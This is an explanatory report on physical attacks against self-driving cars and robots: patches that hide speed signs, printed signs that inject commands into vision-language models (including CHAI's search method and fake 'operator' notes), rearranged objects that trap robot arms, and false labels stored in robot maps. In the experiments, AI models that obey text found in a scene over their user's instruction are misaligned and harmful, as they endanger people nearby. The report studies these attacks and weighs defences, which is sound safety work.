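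The low speed of the tests may have made the cars look safer than they are. At 5 mph, a car that can read a sign from 50 metres and needs a full second to store it gets about 22 chances to do so. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would then succeed on 9% of drives. At 30 mph the car gets fewer than four chances, and the same attack would succeed on 68% of drives. Motion blur might spoil some patterns at higher speeds, but the formula gives no reason to assume that a car able to resist an attack in a car park will also resist it on the road.

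### Newer attacks on production cars

Later attacks have had more success. The DiffSign posters, which look like street art or logos, are appearing attacks, so the car's memory should help the attacker. Ma and colleagues tested them on two production cars from unnamed major brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side, and moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs overall.

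In these runs, the researchers recorded what the car displayed but did not test whether it would brake. They studied braking in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. Two older kinds of poster never made it stop, largely because the car recognised them too late to react.

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, hid real speed limit signs from production cars. They used patches of retroreflective material, which makes road signs shine at night by sending light back towards its source. By day the patch matches the colour of the sign around it. When headlights hit it, it shines back at the car and changes how the sign looks to the camera. A program chooses the patch's size and position. On research models, these optimised patches usually succeeded more than 80% of the time, while randomly placed ones succeeded at most 24% of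 the time.

The researchers drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign at 5 km/h, 20 times each with and without the patch.

| Car | Read the plain sign | Read the patched sign | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 19 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 | 60% |
| Nissan e-Note | 18 of 20 runs | 5 of 20 | 75% |

The attack's reported success rates include some missed signs that the cars would have missed anyway, since both occasionally failed to recognize the plain sign. The patch still had a large effect, lowering recognition by 55 percentage points on the Yaris and 65 on the e-Note.

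Tsuruoka and colleagues think the patch overcomes the cars' memory of signs because it reflects the headlights at any angle throughout the approach. The patch also needs fairly dim light. In a separate test on a research model, their stop sign patch worked only below about 900 lux, the light level roughly 20 minutes before sunset, though a speed limit patch still worked at 4,000 lux. Wang and colleagues tested in sunlight of at least 25,000 lux, so the two studies are compatible, and a car that reads signs well at noon may still be vulnerable in the evening.

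The two cars also failed differently. The Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, while the e-Note misread the sign as 60. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of a misreading depends on whether the car replaces it with a later reading. If it does, a speed limit attack has to work in the last stretch before the sign; otherwise, the car keeps its first reading.

The effect of a misread sign depends on how the car uses the reading. If the car only displays the speed limit, the driver still chooses the speed and can see the sign, and a small patch may not fool them. The risk is greater when the car itself acts on the reading. Tsuruoka and colleagues mention Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which stops at stop signs and follows speed limits.

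### Tests in 2026 and attacks on public roads

No published test from 2026 appears to have tried altered signs on a production car's own sign reader or on a robotaxi. Zimmer and colleagues reported their infrared attack to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others, but they had tested it on research models. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that map data may not protect a car, because a car that sees a 20 km/h sign where its map has 80 km/h will probably brake.

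*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and displays a series of patches that steer it to a destination the attacker has chosen. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the researchers also tried it on a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. It would be serious if it worked on a robotaxi, but attacks that fool one part of a driving system often fail against the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

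There also appears to be no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an altered sign or a computed pattern to deceive a car on a public road. People do, however, interfere with self-driving cars on purpose. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who stopped Waymos using only traffic cones and his own car.

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that these attacks are rare, since a series of crashes at altered signs would probably attract attention. One likely reason they are rare is that attackers have simpler options, such as taking down a stop sign, which works on every make of car and on human drivers.

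But the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that they would fail, and it can't rule out a few that nobody noticed. The Yaris and the e-Note missed plain signs in 5% and 10% of runs, so a driver whose car misses a sign has little reason to suspect an attack. Crashes can also have other causes. In WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a spokesperson for the US road safety regulator acknowledged that some driver-assistance systems had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights ahead. To identify an attack, an investigator would have to examine the sign before anyone cleaned or replaced it, and know what the car had read at the time.

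## Can words on a sign take control of a robot?

In laboratory tests, words on a sign can often take control of a robot. Researchers have misdirected small robots, simulated drones and driving software by putting words in front of the camera, sometimes in more than 90% of trials. These systems were prototypes that relied on a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, to make decisions. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a robotaxi.

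The attacks on road signs in the previous sections make a system misread or miss what is in front of it. In the attacks described here, the system reads the words correctly but makes the mistake of acting on them.

### From wrong labels to unwanted commands

In a typographic attack, text placed in a scene makes a model label an object by the words rather than by its appearance. The first well-known cases involved CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that some of CLIP's artificial neurons respond to a concept in several forms, such as a photo, a drawing or the written name. OpenAI warned that this degree of abstraction made a new kind of attack possible. When the researchers put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, and The Decoder reported that the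 word "pizza" made CLIP label a dog as a pizza.

CLIP converts a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and each possible label into another, then picks the label whose vector points in the most similar direction. It learned from captioned images, many of which contain writing, so it gives a picture of the word "iPod" a vector similar to that of a picture of an iPod. The vector for an apple with an "iPod" note on it is roughly the sum of the vectors for the apple and the note. Suppose this sum has a similarity of 0.20 with "apple" and 0.25 with "iPod". CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so this small difference gives "iPod" a probability of over 99%.

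The picture does contain both things, and CLIP makes fewer of these errors when people give it better-worded labels. But other models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

Newer vision-language models write whole answers instead of choosing a label. One part of the model turns the picture into the same kind of vectors that the model uses for words, and a language model then writes the answer from these vectors and the user's request. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes two ways text in a picture can mislead such a model. The model may treat the text as evidence about the scene, as CLIP did, or as an instruction.

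The second case is indirect prompt injection, which attackers also carry out through web pages. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) points out that when the target is a robot, the user's instruction stays the same and the attacker's text arrives with the robot's observations. A model can often tell that the words are on a sign, but nothing in its input marks them as part of the scene rather than an instruction.

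### How CHAI designs a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding signs that change what a robot does. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or its software and can only put a sign or screen where the camera will see it. But the attacker can test signs beforehand on the vision-language model the robot uses, and knows the model's task and the developers' standing instructions. Knowing those instructions is a considerable advantage, though developers sometimes publish or leak them.

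One of their targets was DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about a car's camera images and then selects what the car should do. In one scene, with pedestrians crossing ahead, DriveLM still chose to stop when shown a sign with the word "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, DriveLM chose to proceed.

CHAI therefore searches for the wording and the appearance of a sign together, in two stages:

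1. A second language model suggests a short phrase. A program draws it on several pictures in plain, high-contrast colours and checks whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The second model receives the result and suggests another phrase, until there is a list of about ten.
2. The program tries random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It keeps those that work on the most pictures and samples more often from similar combinations in the next round.

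The search looks for the sign *π* that maximises

Σᵢ 1[*f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, *π*)) = *yᵢ*]

where *Iᵢ* is one of the pictures, *g* adds the sign to it, *p* is the text the developers give the model, *f* is the model's answer and *yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the pictures on which the sign works. As in expectation over transformation, a single sign has to work in many views, but this search needs no gradients and so can target a model whose inner workings are secret.

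In the drone landing test, the researchers also designed a separate sign for each picture. Against GPT-4o, these signs worked 84% of the time on the pictures they were designed for but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures at once worked 73% of the time on the original pictures and 71% on new ones, which makes them more useful to an attacker who doesn't know where the drone will be.

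Wording mattered more than colour, but the signs worked best when both were well chosen. In the same landing test, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the study, says it is not yet clear why appearance makes such a difference.

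### What CHAI achieved

Burbano and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They used more than a hundred pictures in total.

| System | What the attacker wanted | Success with GPT-4o | Success with InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrack, which finds objects for a drone | Mistake a civilian car for a police car | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| DriveLM | Choose a dangerous action | 81.8% | 54.7% |
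| Drone emergency landing, simulated pictures | Choose the crowded roof | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | Drive on into the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Small robotic car, sign to one side | Drive on into the obstacle | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for CloudTrack, 95.5%, which press reports have repeated. The two figures above come from the paper's detailed results.

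Some of the errors counted as successful attacks would have happened without a sign. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in at most about 6% of cases when there was no sign, so the attack caused nearly all of its errors. InternVL made many more mistakes without a sign. On new DriveLM pictures, it gave the wrong answer 33% of the time without a sign and 51% with one, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

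A second small car blocked the robotic car's way. The researchers printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene with the robotic car's own camera, varying the light and the positions. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide with something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed. Such explanations don't always reveal what caused an answer, but this one shows that the model had not simply missed the danger.

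The drone also flew complete landings in a simulator, where its view changed continuously as it approached. It chose the safe roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

### Prototypes and robotaxis

The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, overstates the evidence. The researchers tested DriveLM on photos of real streets to which they had digitally added signs, and the only physical vehicle they used was a small robot in a university building.

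In all of these prototypes, a single model's output determines what the vehicle does. A robotaxi such as Waymo's also has lidar, radar, a detailed map and software that keeps the car away from people and objects. Even if a sign caused a language model to classify the road as clear, other parts of the system could still stop the car.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that these models are still too slow for safety-critical driving decisions. Developers mostly use them in cars for supporting tasks such as describing a scene. However, a main reason to put such a model in a car is to help with unusual situations, like a blocked road or a person directing traffic by hand. If the model makes the final decision in those situations, a well-placed sign could change what the car does, even though the same sign would do nothing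 on an ordinary drive.

### Attacking without knowing the question

The CHAI attacker knows what the developers have asked the model to do, but someone who leaves a sign in a shopping centre usually won't know what a passing robot's user has asked it to do. Ling and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. Their attacker also cannot test anything on the target system and knows only basic public facts about it, such as its name.

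In a small experiment, a command in a picture worked better when it addressed the chatbot by name. The researchers told four chatbots that their name was Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in the picture. Two of the four obeyed a general command in the picture to ignore the question. All four obeyed when the command was addressed to "Nova", and none did when it was addressed to "Bob".

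Ling and colleagues use a language model to generate about 100 commands that include the target's name. They paste each command into pictures of the environment at random sizes and angles, and an openly available model tries to read it. They score each command by its average cross-entropy, which is −log *p* summed over the pieces of the text, where *p* is the probability the reading model gives the correct next piece. They select the command with the lowest score because it is the easiest to read. They then use CLIP to find which parts of the scene tend to attract a model's attention, and the attacker puts the text there on an ordinary object such as a paper bag.

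The researchers tested ten models in two simulators with more than 100 user requests to answer questions, plan tasks or navigate. The attacks' success rates ranged from 16% to 98% and were above 70% in most cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, at 16% to 35%. On a real vehicle that sent camera images to a server, six models failed 80% to 98% of navigation tasks.

These rates may be somewhat too high, because an attack counted as successful whenever the answer contained a particular word, such as "stop". An answer that only quoted the sign, or a correct answer that happened to use the word, would also count as a success.

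The attack also worked less often from farther away or at an angle. Depending on the model, it succeeded in 81% to 99% of cases from one metre, but in only 5% to 36% from five metres. At an angle of 60° it succeeded in 3% to 31%, although the researchers describe it as highly robust to changes in viewpoint. But a robot driving towards the sign will get a better view, and the attacker may need only one wrong answer from the model along the way.

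### Which notes work

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, compared different kinds of text. They photographed a robot arm's workspace, a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, and asked three models which item to pick up and where to put it. The arm did not move. They tested 20 hostile notes and a neutral one that wished the reader a nice day. The neutral note never produced the attacker's result, so the mere presence of text was not enough to cause it.

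The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, out of 1,800 trials each. These trials provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers ran each of 180 combinations of note, command and layout ten times per model, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes made to look authoritative, such as fake operator messages or safety rules, worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the user's command. More detailed commands did not always help. When the user spelled out the full sorting rule, notes with a different rule worked in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini, but they never worked with simpler commands. Samarakoon and colleagues think that stating a rule gives the note something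 to overwrite.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This suggests that the models gave the note too much authority rather than confusing it with the user's own words. Qwen's resistance may be less reassuring than it looks, because its explanation did not mention the note in about 80% of the attacks it resisted. If Qwen mostly overlooked the text, a larger or more striking sign might work better.

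### Are newer models safer?

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, and no other published test with signs in a physical scene appears to have done so. The newest model they tested is Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it and 11 other models in *Devil in the Lens*. They printed misleading text, placed it indoors and took more than 200 photos with Meta smart glasses. Some signs were meant to send a visually impaired user the wrong way or hide the fact that there were stairs ahead.

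Across all tasks, attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time from one metre and 29.7% from 2.5 metres. The most vulnerable model was Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the largest, with rates of 66.7% and 28.6% at the same distances. Attacks on a much smaller Qwen model succeeded 7.1% of the time from one metre. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they read signs better. Burbano and colleagues give the same explanation for why their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL.

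A model's size alone doesn't determine how well it resists such attacks, because Anthropic's Claude models were among the more resistant ones, and developers can train models to resist. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training exercises in which a poster, map or photograph in a web search result contains an instruction, and the model earns a reward for ignoring it and finishing its original task. It is unclear how well such training carries over to a robot that sees a sign through its own camera.

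### Why a robot can't ignore all text

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but the other studies did. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) wrote instructions on objects such as whiteboards and asked models to describe the surroundings. They counted an attack as successful only if the text changed the description, not if the model just reported the text. In real rooms and outdoors, the attacks succeeded in 52% to 56% of 216 images, some of which were blurred or otherwise altered copies. They tested defences in virtual scenes.

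| Defence | Tested by | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene | Samarakoon and colleagues | GPT-4o: 27.0% to 6.7%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 29.4% to 0.3% |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene | Li and Chen | GPT-4o-mini: 65.1% to 43.4%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 63.1% to 48.6% |
| Ask the model again whether its plan follows the user's command | Samarakoon and colleagues | GPT-4o: 27.0% to 4.1%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 29.4% to 2.9% |
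| Cover all text before the model sees the picture | Samarakoon and colleagues | 0% for all three models |
| Blur only suspicious text | Li and colleagues | Questions about stairs, Qwen3-VL-235B: 100% to 15.3%; directions, Gemini 3 Flash: 53.8% to 7.6% |

Telling the model to ignore instructions worked much better in the sorting task than in Li and Chen's test. The models and texts were different, but the task may also help explain the gap. A note is irrelevant to sorting fruit, but a description of a room should normally include what is written on the whiteboard. Li and Chen also asked a model to output a code word if a picture contained instructions. It missed every attack and wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean pictures.

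Covering all text stopped every attack in the sorting task, but that task required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that the same defence could stop a robot from finding the right warehouse shelf or reading a medicine label. A car that ignored text would miss notices about closed roads and diversions. Burbano and colleagues mention videos of self-driving cars that already struggle when road workers communicate with them using signs.

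One compromise is to remove only dangerous text. Li and colleagues' filter finds each piece of text in a picture, has a language model score how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and blurs it if the score is above 0.7. The filter worked well on their own signs. Ling and colleagues had less success with a simpler filter that covered only certain keywords, because their attack doesn't depend on obviously malicious words.

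Deciding what a filter should look for is also hard. A car has to obey a real diversion sign, even though the sign is a command from a stranger. The sign in CHAI's landing test only claimed that the roof was safe, and the one in the police car test was a false label, so neither gave a command. A filter that removed commands and kept statements would block the diversion sign and might let both attacks through. If a robot also saves what it reads to a map, a false label can remain there after the sign is gone.

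In a home, a robot can learn whose instructions to accept, so it could check who wrote a sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that this approach fails on public streets and in disaster zones, where a robot may have to follow directions from people it has never met. They suggest that the robot should judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and task. In the landing test, that would mean giving more weight to the people visible on the roof than to the sign.

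A simple version of this idea would let signs make a robot more cautious but never less. A car could stop because of a sign, but would need other evidence before driving on. This would have blocked CHAI's "Proceed" sign but not the attacks in which Ling and colleagues told a robot to stop what it was doing, so anyone with a printer could still stop the robot.

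## What if every object in view is real?

An attacker can mislead a robot by moving ordinary objects, without using a printed pattern or a written command. In simulated tests, researchers moved objects by half a metre or less, and robots that usually did a job safely then caused an accident more than 80% of the time. The robots still identified the object they had to handle but made mistakes in handling it.

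### A desk with a trap

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can rearrange a room before a robot starts work. The attacker can't add objects, change the robot's instruction, or touch its software or cameras.

Suppose a user asks the robot to clear a desk that has a book and a heavy vase on it. The researchers built each situation of this kind in three versions:

- In the safe scene, the objects stand in an ordinary layout and the robot can remove the book without harm.
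- In the trap scene, the vase stands on the book, so the same movement brings it down.
- In the null-trap scene, the vase stands beside the book. This looks about as unusual as the trap, but removing the book does no harm.

A simulator ran each trap for 30 seconds to check that nothing fell by itself. It then performed the usual movement, which had to cause an accident in the trap scene but in neither of the other two scenes. Five volunteers also had to agree that every layout looked plausible. This produced 143 templates covering seven kinds of trap, such as a microwave door that swings into a nearby object.

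Liu and colleagues tested four vision-language-action policies and ACT, a simpler policy that turns camera images into movements. They also tested two predictive world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, which might be expected to foresee the accidents.

| Model | Safe scenes: task done without harm | Trap scenes: accident | Null-trap scenes: accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% |
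| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |

The trap rates come from 140 runs per model. The predictive world models did no better than the others, though they were trained on at most 200 scenes, all safe. A stricter measure counts only pairs of runs in which the robot did the safe task properly and then caused an accident in the matching trap. By that measure, the attack success rate was between 56% and 87%.

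The researchers repeated the test on physical robots with three of the policies, in 420 runs for each type of scene. The robots caused accidents in 82.4% of trap scenes and 1.2% of null-trap scenes. They completed only 59.0% of the safe tasks. The accident rate can be higher than the completion rate because a robot that pulls out the book and then drops it fails at the task but still brings down the vase.

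Four of the seven kinds of trap don't fit the idea of rearrangement well. Two involve putting plastic into a hot pan or a running microwave, which seems dangerous wherever the objects are, and two depend on how fast the robot moves or how deeply it grips. But in the three kinds that plainly depend on position, the physical robots caused accidents in 84% of runs, so the main result holds without the other four.

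### What the null-trap scenes rule out

The null-trap scenes help rule out other explanations for the accidents. If the unfamiliar layout had confused the robots, or if they were clumsy enough to knock over anything heavy nearby, they would also have had accidents when the vase stood beside the book, but there were almost none.

However, the control can't show why the robots fail. A machine that replayed one recorded movement without looking at the scene would produce the same pattern, because the researchers kept only scenes in which the usual movement causes harm in the trap and nowhere else. The models behaved rather like such a machine, since on average 86% of their actions were identical in the safe and trap scenes.

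A robot might not see that the vase rests on the book, or see this but not predict the fall. If its training only rewarded copying demonstrations, it might also predict the fall and have no reason to avoid it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish failures of prediction from errors in perception or movement. In a smaller test, models were much better at answering whether one object supported another than at judging what an action would do, which suggests that prediction is at least part of the problem.

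People can see the danger easily. Ten volunteers viewed pictures of 30 scenes, each with its instruction, and judged whether the robot's action would cause a hazard. They recognised 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe scenes. Their task was easier than the robots' because the researchers asked them directly about danger, while the robots only had an instruction such as "clear the desk". But Liu and colleagues report that AI models scored close to chance when they had to predict consequences.

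### A second model that checks the consequences

Targeted training improved this greatly. The researchers trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on scenes from EnvTrap, each with a proposed action and a description of its result. The trained model then served as a safety module that checked the robot's next action in about 0.16 seconds. If it predicted a hazard, the system blocked the action and the robot had to plan again.

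In simulation, the module cut the average accident rate of the five action policies in trap scenes from 83.4% to 7.2%. The robots also completed fewer safe tasks, 82.0% instead of 87.1%. On physical robots, the accident rate fell from 82.4% to 19.5%, and the overall completion rate for safe tasks barely changed.

The module was less reliable with hazards that were not in its training material. GPT-5 designed two such hazards without seeing the EnvTrap categories. In one, an object falls when a drawer opens, and in the other, an object sits in the path of a door. With the module, the accident rate across three policies fell from 84.2% to 24.2% of 120 runs, while success in safe scenes fell from 63.3% to 55.8%.

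Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the protected robots completed the job safely in trap scenes. A robot that refuses to pull out the book may leave the desk uncleared. That is better than a broken vase, but an attacker who only wants to stop the robot can exploit the refusal.

### Stopping a car with cardboard boxes

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, had already found this weakness in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Apollo's software assumed a car 2.11 metres wide and kept 0.4 metres clear of objects on each side, so it needed a gap of 2.91 metres. If someone placed two boxes just outside the edges of a 2.7-metre lane, the software would treat the lane as blocked, even though the car would fit with almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side.

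Autoware kept an even larger distance of 1.2 metres. In a simulator, it stopped about 10 metres before two boxes well outside the lane and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand between a cardboard box and a bin in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. The software detected both objects correctly and chose to stop in every frame, so a better camera or object detector would not have helped.

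Wan and colleagues found nine such weaknesses and traced eight of them to overly cautious settings or rules. These are hard to fix, because a smaller safety margin might stop the attack but cause a collision with something else. They did not count cases where an object is directly in the car's path, since a car should stop for that.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one car that began flashing orange lights and stayed where it was. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) watched the group stop three cars in one evening. On their best night that week, the activists stopped about ten.

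It is much less clear why the cars stopped. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but Waymo called the activists' understanding of its cars "incorrect" and gave no other explanation. Neither Waymo nor its competitor Cruise answered when NPR asked why cones disable the cars. Wan suggested in NPR's report that developers make such software too cautious, but his research did not cover either company's cars. The cone might also have blocked a sensor, or the cars might stop for any unexpected object on the hood.

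Stopping may have been the right decision. A human driver with a cone on the hood would also stop, then get out and remove it. An empty robotaxi has to wait for somebody to remove it, so the service is easy to disrupt even if its software recognises every object correctly.

Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that protesters also take advantage of the way Waymo's self-driving cars stop when a person is very close. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of an occupied Waymo and threatened the people inside for six minutes.

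### A stop sign on a shirt

In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stood near a road in a shirt with a stop sign printed on it, and a Waymo stopped. Carscoops reported that some viewers thought the car might have stopped because Carr seemed about to step into the road. He then repeated the test from the footpath. According to CarExpert, the shirt stopped several cars, and a car drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt.

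An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) states as fact that the car mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. The car's reaction when the shirt was hidden does suggest that the stop sign mattered. But a car at an ordinary stop sign stops briefly and drives on when the way is clear, and this one reportedly waited. Perhaps the software took Carr for a road worker holding up a sign, in which case waiting would have been sensible. A roadside video can't show how the software interpreted the scene.

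### Tyres on bombers

Russia has laid tyres on parked aircraft. The tyres are real objects, but they may stop a system from recognising the aircraft under them. Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings. The War Zone, a defence news site, inferred that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images of a target.

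A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation. But in the transcript of the event, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore mentions neither Russia nor missiles in that passage. She was explaining that soldiers need to be able to retrain models quickly because, if it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can switch to another covering the next day. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse image recognition, but it doesn't show what Russia intended or whether any missile missed.

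In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes drones closing in on aircraft, many with tyres on their wings. The tyres didn't protect every plane, but this is weak evidence of how well they work against AI. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Ukraine trained algorithms on aircraft in museums, while Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cautions that full details are unknown. If a human pilot chose the target on a screen, the tyres would have made little difference. Ukraine's security service also selected the footage it released, so nobody can use it to compare covered aircraft with uncovered ones.

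Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the ground at Engels-2. If The War Zone is right about their purpose, the tyres are a hiding attack and the outlines are an appearing attack. But David Allvin, then the head of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable fighter jet alone would not be a convincing decoy, because the other side's algorithms would also look for signs of normal activity around it.

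### Attack or accident?

Liu and colleagues have good reason to present EnvTrap as an attack, because the attacker needs no technical skill and can choose the time and place. Wan and colleagues make the same argument about cars, noting that boxes may end up beside a road by chance, but an attacker could put them outside a fire station.

On the other hand, these layouts can arise by accident. People often put heavy things on top of books, and the researchers used an EnvTrap scene only if the volunteers found it plausible. Someone who can reach the vase could also knock it over themselves. From this point of view, the robot fails to predict what its actions will do, and it needs the same fix whether or not anyone means harm.

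The second description seems to fit the current evidence better, since no attacker in the experiments studied a particular robot or its safety module to find a way past it. Still, the choice of description affects how to judge a defence. If traps arise by chance, the average accident rate matters most, and the module lowered it to 19.5% on physical robots. But an attacker would choose the layout most likely to cause an accident. When an obstacle stood between the arm and its target, the robots still caused accidents in 35% to 50% of runs with the module on, depending on the policy.

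## How do false observations get into maps and robot memory?

A false observation can outlast the sign, light or edit that caused it if a system saves it. The system writes the observation to a stored world model, such as a map, and later acts on that record without checking it again. Other machines that use the same record can then repeat the mistake.

Robots save observations so they don't have to search for the same cup every time, and mapping services save them so they can warn drivers about traffic jams ahead. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a robot's memory can keep records for later use without changing the model itself. Once somebody finds a false record, deleting it is therefore enough to correct the memory. Records also go out of date. If someone moves the cup, the robot may reach for its old position.

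### A sticker in a robot's map

*Not What You Asked For*, by Ali Iranmanesh and Peng Liu, describes how a false label can stay in a household robot's memory. In simulated homes, a robot had to find an object and carry it to another place. The researchers put a sticker printed with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, so that the robot would see it before the real object.

A detector called DETIC outlines each object in the robot's view. CLIP, the model that classified an apple with an "iPod" note on it as an iPod, then scores how well each outlined object matches the request. If the best match scores above 0.28, the software labels it as the requested object and saves the label in a 3D map made of 5-centimetre cubes. After that, the planning software takes the object's position from the map and never checks the label against a new picture.

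A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. In scenes without stickers, the requested objects scored 0.28 to 0.30, and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the requested object's name on it scores about as high as the object itself, so a threshold that excluded the sticker would exclude the object too.

The original robot did not have this weakness, because it came from HomeRobot, a public test system in which DETIC also names the objects, and DETIC does not respond to text. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to imitate other robots that depend on models of this kind, so their result applies to robots that use CLIP in this way. They also confirmed that stickers misled EmbCLIP, a separate system that can only navigate.

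Without a sticker, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed another 49 only at the last step, putting the object down. The researchers tested the attack on these 59 tasks because the robot might have failed the others anyway. With the sticker, it picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). In 7 of those 40, it delivered the wrong object to the destination. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object there but could not put it down, as had happened without the sticker.

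In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot wrongly picked up the sticker itself. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough and does not model how a gripper touches an object, so a real robot might have failed to lift the sticker. In the other three cases, the robot took a knife because the sticker was visible behind it. These cases are more worrying, since a real robot could pick up a knife and hand it to someone.

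In several tasks, the robot labelled the sticker early, explored the room for a few seconds, and then returned to the saved position to pick it up. In all 40 successful attacks, it acted on the saved label without checking again. But the sticker was also back in view by then, so a robot that looked again might have made the same mistake. The experiment shows that the false label guided the robot's later actions, but not how much less often the attack would have worked without the map.

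This matters for the three defences that Iranmanesh and Liu propose but do not test. The first is to save a label only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles, and the second is to run CLIP again just before the robot grasps the object. Both should help with the knife, since the sticker is behind it from only some angles. If a sticker is readable from every angle, CLIP may give the same wrong answer each time. The third is to require an extra check whenever an object has printed text on it, but so many kitchen packets and bottles have text on them that the robot would need the check often.

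The robot could also check CLIP's label against DETIC's, which the software discards when CLIP's score is high enough. Text does not affect DETIC, so a sticker would be unlikely to fool both. The robot would then need a rule for cases where the two disagree because DETIC has made an ordinary mistake.

### Maps that cars draw as they drive

Self-driving systems often use a road map that gives the position of lanes and road edges to within centimetres. Such maps are expensive to make and soon go out of date, so developers have turned to online map construction, in which a neural network draws the map from the car's cameras while the car is moving. The network outputs lines for road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, and the planning software uses these lines to choose a path.

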